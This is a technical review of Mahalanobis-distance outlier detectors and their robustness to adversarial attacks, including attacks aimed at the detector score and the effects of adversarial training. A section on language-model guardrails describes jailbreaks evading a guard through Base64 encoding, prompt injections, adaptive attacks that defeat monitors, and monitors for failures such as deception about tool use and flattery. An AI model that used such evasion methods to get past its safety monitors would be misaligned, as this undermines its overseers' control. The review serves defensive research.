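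Multiplying the two parts avoids the need to weight them, because rescaling either one doesn't affect the ranking. With the same settings throughout, the product had the best average AUROC of the methods compared across natural, medical and industrial images. The layer-weighting detector with real outliers was still the best on the medical tasks, so trained weights can be useful when representative outliers are available.

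Ray's method joins two layers of a ResNet in a similar way, then adds a second detector, a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. Ray trained this network on 5,000 house-number images and 2,000 noise images. In the published tests of an earlier version, removing the house-number images from training raised the average AUROC from 93.7% to 93.8%, and the AUROC on house numbers from 91.6% to 92.2%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the house-number images made no measurable difference, although Ray describes their removal as harmful. No test removed the noise images as well, so it is unclear whether the second detector needed any negative examples.

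## Does the detector catch adversarial attacks, including new ones and ones aimed at it?

The full Mahalanobis detector catches most adversarial examples when trained on the same kind of attack, and often nearly as many when trained on FGSM alone. But these standard attacks are designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who targets the Mahalanobis score itself can make outliers look normal without changing any pixel by more than 0.4% of its range. Recent detectors for language models apply the same score to suspicious prompts, and their results depend heavily on the assumed attacker.

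### Known attacks

To detect attacks, Lee and colleagues used attacked images as negative examples and normal images, with and without added random noise, as positive examples. They fitted the layer weights and step size on 10% of the test images and evaluated the detector on the rest.

They compared it with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a point. LID relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the data lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours, and if they fill a solid block, eight times as many. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th of $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

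$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They argue that normal images lie near a surface with relatively few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image off that surface, to a place where the nearest neighbours come from several surfaces and the LID estimate rises. Their detector computes LID at each layer and combines the values with logistic regression, a design that Lee and colleagues adapted for the Mahalanobis score.

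The table gives the AUROC of both detectors on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Largest pixel change, on average | LID, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.25 | 99.69% | 99.94% | 99.69% | 99.94% |
| BIM | 0.26 | 96.28% | 99.57% | 95.38% | 98.91% |
| DeepFool | 0.36 | 88.51% | 91.57% | 71.86% | 78.06% |
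| CW | 0.08 | 82.23% | 95.84% | 77.53% | 93.90% |

When the Mahalanobis and LID detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, the Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of classifier and attack. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where it scored 83.4% and LID scored 85.1%.

The introduction of the 2018 paper describes 95.8% as the share of CW images caught at the 95% threshold, but the results table lists that figure as an AUROC. The share caught is probably lower, because the FGSM-trained detector for the same network had an AUROC of 95.5% on images of house numbers but a detection rate of only 75.8%.

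### New attacks

A defender may not know which attack to expect, so Lee and colleagues also trained the detector on FGSM images alone and tested it on the other three attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this lowered AUROC by less than one point on BIM, about two on CW, and 13.5 on DeepFool. On the SVHN ResNet, AUROC on DeepFool fell from 95.7% to 72.2%. The FGSM-trained Mahalanobis detector still outperformed the FGSM-trained LID detector in all 18 tests on unseen attacks.

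In the simplified model of layer weights from the earlier sections, the AUROCs on the CIFAR-10 ResNet imply cosine similarities to FGSM (where 1 is a perfect match) of about 0.87 for BIM, 0.89 for CW and 0.56 for DeepFool. BIM loses less AUROC than CW despite a similar cosine because it is easier to detect in the first place. DeepFool is the hardest to detect and the least similar to FGSM.

BIM understandably resembles FGSM, because it repeats FGSM in small steps and its largest pixel change was almost the same. DeepFool searches for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, so it probably concentrates its changes in fewer pixels and leaves the features close to the boundary between two classes. But CW also searches for small changes, and detection transfers to it well, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the attacks layer by layer might settle this,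 but that can't be done from the published results.

When Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated these tests, their FGSM-trained detector was within three points of the original AUROC in 17 of the 18 tests on unseen attacks. The exception was CW on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where they got 80.2% and Lee and colleagues got 86.2%. But on real outliers, their results with FGSM training differed from the original ones by up to 28 points. FGSM images therefore seem to be a more reliable substitute for other attacks than for real outliers such as house numbers or scenes.

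A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence can fail badly on attacks it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues tested an older detector that combines the maximum softmax probability with a measure of how densely training examples surround the input in feature space. When trained on FGSM images and tested on BIM images, it usually rated attacked images as more normal than unmodified ones, with an AUROC of 16.2% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 3.1% for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

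Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same kind of reversal when they added ODIN's score, which also comes from the softmax output, to a Mahalanobis detector that ignores class labels. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the AUROC on BIM fell from 98.1% to 9.0%. This is probably because FGSM and BIM change the classifier's confidence in opposite directions, so the weight learned from FGSM has the wrong sign for BIM. The Mahalanobis score is less prone to this problem because it gets much of its information from feature directions that the classifier hardly uses.

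### What the standard tests leave out

FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW are designed to make the classifier err, and none of them uses the Mahalanobis score. Any unusual features they produce are a side effect, which an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid. Tests with these attacks therefore can't show how well the detector would work against such an attacker.

Even without such an attacker, results can depend on the attack's settings. Ma and colleagues used default settings, described their detector as a proof of concept and left variations in attack strength for later work. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested some of those variations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It found that LID's performance depends on how confident the attack makes the classifier in its wrong answer. LID was also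 ineffective against adversarial examples made with a different network, which is a serious weakness because an attacker can make them without access to the network under attack.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also point out that researchers had already bypassed earlier detectors based on hidden features fairly easily. A high detection rate on attacks that ignore the detector is therefore an optimistic estimate. It may hold for careless attackers, but it gives no assurance against someone who knows how the detector works.

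### Attacks on the score itself

Lee and colleagues did run one test in which the attacker knows the classifier, the class means and the covariance. They generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class:

$$\min_x\; \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

In one version of the attack, Lee and colleagues minimised the Mahalanobis distance only at the penultimate layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet, and in another they attacked every block. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The full Mahalanobis detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than the maximum softmax probability, ODIN or LID did. Lee and colleagues found input pre-processing especially useful here, and concluded that their method is robust to such attacks.

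The conclusion is too broad, because the test shows only that one way of fooling the detector failed and doesn't cover small changes to natural images. An attacker usually wants to disguise a particular image, such as a photograph that the classifier should reject. That image already has ordinary edges and textures, so its features in the early layers may need little change. An image that looks like noise has to match normal features at every depth, which is probably harder, and a person would notice it immediately. The published objective also omits the input pre-processing and the learned layer weights, both of which affect the final score.

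In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) altered images to change their Mahalanobis score instead of their predicted class. He used a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers. He reports this score as a distance, so a higher number means a more unusual image. A small change to a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab raised its distance from about 1,000, which is typical of normal images, to about 2,800, which is typical of outliers. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane lowered its distance from about 2,800 to about 600.

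An attack that raises the distance makes the detector reject valid inputs, while one that lowers it lets outliers through. Fort measured the second effect on 128 images from each outlier set, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

| Outliers | Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
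| CIFAR-10 | Plain Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| SVHN | Plain Mahalanobis | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| SVHN | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 43.2% |

The altered outliers tended to look more normal than real CIFAR-100 images, except under the relative score on CIFAR-10. House numbers were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images before the attack but harder after it, so being far from the training data did not protect against the attack.

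The relative score held up much better on CIFAR-10, possibly because it cancels many feature directions, so an attacker gains nothing by changing features along them. Its advantage was much smaller on house numbers.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 outliers, the plain score's AUROC fell to about 55% on each network alone and to 68.7% when the two scores were averaged. Averaging the relative scores worked best, with AUROC falling from 97.7% to 78.6%. That is a drop of 19 points, although the published table lists about 9. Fort calls both measures partial remedies.

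Image size made an even larger difference. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images before altering them. When he altered the original 32 × 32 images and then enlarged them, the plain score's AUROC fell only to 93.1%. The enlarged images have 144 times as many pixel values, and many tiny changes can add up to a large one, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued about FGSM. The smaller drop is little reassurance for most users, because an attacker who can submit full-size images can alter all of those pixel values directly.

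Fort's attacker needs to know the network and the fitted Gaussians. Lee and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, because computing the means and covariance requires information about the training data. This objection is reasonable for private data but much weaker for public datasets, because anyone with the network can use them to compute the means and covariance. Fort tested scores from a single layer, not the layer-weighting detector. Combining layers could make an attack harder, since the attacker would have to make the features look normal at several depths at once, but his results don't measure this effect.

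### Jailbreak prompts as outliers

Several recent systems use Mahalanobis distances to protect language models. Many of them target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Guardrails, which are separate classifiers that check prompts before they reach the model, can miss harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used guardrail with eight billion parameters. The guardrail blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

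AdaptiveGuard treats unfamiliar jailbreaks as outliers. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. For each prompt, it averages the features of all tokens at the second-to-last layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance to each class, using the same covariance matrix for both. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, it flags the prompt and uses it to update the guardrail.

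Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It therefore also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. When updated on flagged jailbreaks, the guardrail took a median of two steps to reach its best defence rate on a new attack type.

The results depend on strong assumptions about the attacks. The training data included 17,176 jailbreak prompts, so the network learned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The test therefore measures transfer from known jailbreaks to others, much like training on FGSM and testing on CW. It doesn't show that a detector trained without attack examples would work.

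The design also assumes that jailbreaks look unusual. The ordinary training prompts were natural-language requests of under 100 characters, while the jailbreaks included ciphers, program code, Zulu translations and role-play templates, so length or format alone might distinguish many of them from ordinary prompts. A harmless request in Zulu or a long piece of code could also look like an outlier. The updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the guardrail learns from false alarms.

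Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, question the idea that jailbreak prompts stand out. In the models they examined, the features of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of harmless ones. The difference appeared only as the model wrote its answer, when the features drifted towards those of openly malicious requests. TrajGuard therefore computes, throughout the answer,

$$r = d^2_{\text{benign}} - d^2_{\text{malicious}}$$

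where each term is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian fitted to one kind of instruction. It averages $r$ over recent tokens and eight layers. If the result stays high for three steps, the system pauses and asks a language model whether the answer is harmful.

TrajGuard stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 jailbreak methods, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. These figures are for the whole system, including the language model's judgement, rather than the Mahalanobis score alone. TrajGuard also needs examples of what it should catch. Liu and colleagues fitted the two Gaussians to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, and chose the layers using features from jailbreaks.

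A detector can also work without attack examples. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how much the features change from one layer to the next and scores each change with a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. It then combines the layers' scores using a second Mahalanobis distance, whose covariance matrix takes the place of learned weights. All the settings come from 200 ordinary examples.

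This detector flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks based on one well-known role-play template, but as few as 62% of those with a softer role-play framing. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a document or email that are meant to redirect the model. The detector flagged all of those written in ordinary text, but missed some that contained program code when the task itself involved code. On Llama-3, it flagged only 43% of code injections in coding tasks, probably because code is normal in that setting.

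As with images, the most useful layer depended on the attack. Jailbreaks tended to stand out in early layers, prompt injections in middle ones, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training, in later ones. Covering all three led to many false alarms, and the detector blocked 12–16% of ordinary inputs in the backdoor tests. A rival detector trained on labelled examples of each attack was more accurate on jailbreaks, with a near-perfect AUROC on three of the four models.

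Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, ran a stricter test of unfamiliar failures. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception about tool use and extreme flattery. They added two outlier detectors trained without outliers, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. At a low false positive rate on ordinary safe conversations, adding the detectors raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%.

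This is a useful gain, and larger than that from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. But more than half of the failures still went undetected, so AdaptiveGuard's 95.5% seems to reflect attacks that were unusually easy to recognise. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the failures in the stricter test involved no attacker and some began with ordinary prompts. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that unfamiliar conversations can be harmless, and they included safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure such false alarms.

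Attackers who adapt to the detector are a problem for language models too. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), adaptive attacks can make the features of jailbreak and benign prompts effectively inseparable at any single layer. The paper's defence instead tracks how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours change from layer to layer.

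## Does adversarial training of the classifier itself help?

"Training with adversarial examples" can also mean adversarial training, in which the classifier itself is trained on attacked images. This changes the network's weights, and so the features that the Mahalanobis method fits its Gaussians to. Lee and colleagues left the network unchanged and used FGSM images only to fit the second detector.

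Few studies have measured Mahalanobis scores on adversarially trained classifiers. In the most direct test, scores from an adversarially trained network resisted attacks better than scores from a conventionally trained one, but were worse at detecting unaltered outliers. The two networks also differed in architecture, so adversarial training may not explain all of the drop in detection.

### Training on attacked normal images

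Standard adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst altered version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The condition on $\delta$ means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. For each batch of images, the training program first attacks every image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially BIM with a random start. It then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.

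Adversarial training needs no outliers, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes two variants that try to limit this drop. TRADES uses separate loss terms for accuracy on the original image and for changes in the output under attack. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a third term, which trains the network on images with the perturbation doubled. Each of these images is given the label that an ordinary network assigns to the image with the original perturbation. This discourages the classifier from ignoring changes larger than those it needs to resist.

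### Adding noise or outliers

Other methods also train the network to be unsure about abnormal inputs, using a second loss term:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x'+\delta,\,\mathcal U)\Big], \qquad J(x,\mathcal U) = -\frac1C\sum_c \log P(y=c\mid x)$$

Here $x'$ is an abnormal input and $\mathcal U$ is the uniform distribution over the $C$ classes. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 if the network assigns 10% to every class, and 4.15 if it assigns 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. The attack looks for a nearby input on which the network is more confident, and training then lowers that confidence.

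The methods differ in which inputs they perturb and in what the user must know about outliers:

| Method | Perturbs normal images | Abnormal training inputs | Perturbs abnormal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, TRADES, HAT | Yes | None | (not applicable) |
| ACET | No | Noise | Yes |
| AOE | Yes | Real outliers | No |
| ALOE | Yes | Real outliers | Yes |
| ATOM | No | Real outliers | Some of them |

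Hein and colleagues proposed ACET in the same paper as their proof about ReLU networks. ACET needs no outlier dataset, but its success depends on whether low confidence around noise carries over to real outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write the same objective with real outliers in place of noise.

Jiefeng Chen and colleagues developed ALOE and ATOM, which both require a collection of real outliers. ATOM adds an extra class for outliers to the classifier and focuses training on outliers that are hard for the network to recognise. It uses the probability of the extra class as its score and rejects an input if that score is high enough, so it does not need a Mahalanobis distance.

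### Mahalanobis scores on adversarially trained networks

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested the plain Mahalanobis score on several of these networks. They averaged results over eight outlier sets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of birds. Methods that needed outliers for training used photographs of food, which were not in the test.

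They attacked the detector's score directly with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, eight times the limit in Fort's attacks. The table gives the AUROC without an attack, with attacked normal images, and with attacked outliers.

| Training data | Classifier | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer, ordinary training | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% |
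| | Standard adversarial training | 77.1% | 42.9% | 52.7% |
| | HAT | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| | AOE | 70.9% | 36.1% | 48.4% |
| | ALOE | 82.7% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformer, ordinary training | 95.1% | 5.3% | 27.9% |
| | Standard adversarial training | 64.9% | 27.8% | 35.7% |
| | HAT | 81.0% | 58.7% | 60.3% |
| | AOE | 74.3% | 40.6% | 53.9% |
| | ALOE | 79.3% | 51.6% | 54.3% |

On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training improved detection of attacked outliers by only three points over the ordinary transformer and worsened detection of unaltered ones by 22 points. HAT had the best results under attack on both datasets, but its AUROC of about 60% is closer to guessing than to reliable detection. When the attack was limited to 4/255, HAT reached 68.8% on attacked CIFAR-10 outliers and 71.1% on attacked CIFAR-100 outliers.

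The drop in performance on unaltered outliers is hard to interpret because the adversarially trained networks were convolutional. In *MahaVar*'s tests of conventionally trained networks, which used different outliers, the plain score averaged 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and 66.9% on CIFAR-100. Compared with those averages, adversarial training seems to do worse on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 standard adversarial training does about as well and HAT does much better. Only a comparison with the same architecture and outliers could show whether adversarial training itself causes these differences.

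Adversarial training did much worse on TinyImageNet. Before any attack, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 39.7% with standard adversarial training, which is worse than guessing, compared with 67.6% with HAT and 95.4% with the ordinary transformer. When the attacker changed outliers by up to 4/255, standard adversarial training and the ordinary transformer both scored 20.8%, while HAT scored 49.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the kind of adversarial training.

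ALOE differs from AOE in that it perturbs the training outliers, which raised the AUROC on unaltered outliers by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The perturbation is meant to improve detection of attacked outliers, but it made almost no difference for attacks at 8/255. At 4/255, it raised the AUROC by six points on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers, and the food photographs used for training probably don't resemble most of the test sets.

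They did not test ACET, and they tested ATOM only with its own score. On CIFAR-10, ATOM had an AUROC of 98.3% without an attack, 44.7% when the outliers were attacked and 15.6% when the normal images were attacked. The last figure is unsurprising because ATOM never trains on perturbed normal images.

### Is Mahalanobis a good choice for a robust network?

Users of an adversarially trained classifier still have to choose a score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed several scores on each network, so this comparison is fair. Without an attack, the Mahalanobis score beat the maximum softmax probability in 9 of 13 combinations of adversarial training method and dataset. With HAT on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score reached 81.0%, compared with 61.2% for the maximum softmax probability.

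The relative Mahalanobis score was less consistent. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) presents it as a robust detector because it lost less than the plain score under a small attack in Fort's tests. Under the stronger attack on CIFAR-10 outliers, it fell from 95.1% to 44.6% on the ordinary transformer. On the HAT networks, it did slightly better than the plain score against attacked CIFAR-10 outliers (60.6%) and much worse on CIFAR-100 (41.6%).

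These results also depend on what the attacker targets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a different detection score for OSAD, an adversarially trained network with extra layers meant to remove noise. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 81.3% when they attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the detector. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, likewise found that an attacker can evade detection on an adversarially trained ResNet by targeting the Mahalanobis distance.

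### The cost in accuracy

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the matched comparison that the earlier test lacks. It tests 21 detectors, including the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores, on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all 50-layer ResNets that differ only in how they were trained. It includes no attacks and gives no separate results for the Mahalanobis scores. The table shows classifiers whose training allowed each pixel to change by up to $\epsilon$.

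| $\epsilon$ in training | Classification accuracy | Mean AUROC of the 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Accuracy and detection both get worse as the training attack gets stronger. The same is true of networks trained against attacks that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. None of the adversarially trained networks had a higher mean AUROC than the network trained with $\epsilon = 0$.

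The average may not describe the Mahalanobis scores well. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC fell steeply with accuracy for confidence-based scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, but only modestly for two other distance-based detectors. They plot the results for each detector, including the two Mahalanobis scores, but don't give numbers.

Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean worse detection, either. Krumpl and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than the original ResNet, mean AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose. The plain Mahalanobis score's AUROC also fell as accuracy rose in Ren and colleagues' DNA experiments.

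### Why it might help

The case for a gain is that adversarial training makes the network respond less to small pixel changes, which could make distances more stable. This is a hypothesis, and it needs more than smoother features. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ transforms every feature vector. The means become $A\mu_c$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the squared distance is

$$(Af-A\mu_c)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Af-A\mu_c) = (f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

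If adversarial training shrank all variation in the features equally, it would not improve the Mahalanobis score, because refitting the covariance would cancel the shrinkage and leave the distance unchanged.

Suppose normal features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, and an attack shifts the features of an image at the class mean by 0.5 in that direction. The shift is five standard deviations, so it adds 25 to the squared distance. If adversarial training cuts the shift to 0.1 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the attack adds 1. But if the standard deviation also falls to 0.02, the attack adds 25 again. Training helps only if it reduces the response to attacks more than it reduces the normal variation between images.

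Another experiment by Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggests that robust features can help detect outliers. They trained a small network to separate the features of normal CIFAR-10 images from those of outliers, some real and some artificial. With features from a HAT classifier, the network's AUROC was 94.3% on unaltered outliers and 86.2% on attacked ones. With features from an ordinary classifier, it was 70.6% and 14.7%. This is a different detector that learns from outliers, so the Mahalanobis score may not improve in the same way.

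### Why it might hurt

Adversarial training could also remove signals that the score uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute much of the score's power to directions in which normal features hardly vary. Small pixel changes and unfamiliar textures can both greatly increase the distance along those directions. In the example above, an outlier that also moved the features by 0.5 would add 25 to the squared distance before adversarial training. If training reduced that movement to 0.1 as well, the outlier would add only 1 and look normal. The smaller movement would make the score both more stable and less sensitive to outliers. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the same directions in matched networks with and without adversarial training.

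Adversarial training also doesn't directly constrain everything the Mahalanobis score measures. The loss depends on the penultimate features only through the logits. With 512 features and ten classes, the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Adversarial training doesn't penalise this movement, but the Mahalanobis distance counts it in full. Training may still make the features more stable in those directions as a side effect, since all features come from the same earlier layers. If it doesn't, an attacker could change the distance without changing the classifier's output.

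A detector's success also depends on how tightly each class's features cluster, which adversarial training may change. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measurements of neural collapse to predict which detectors would do well on a new network, without any outliers for that network. Their predictions transferred from one convolutional architecture to another, but they did not study adversarially trained networks.

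The quickest way to learn more would be to use the ResNets of Krumpl and colleagues, which differ only in the strength of adversarial training. They have already run both Mahalanobis scores on these networks, so exact figures from those runs would show how the training affects detection of unaltered outliers. Attacking the scores on the same networks would show how much robustness the training adds.
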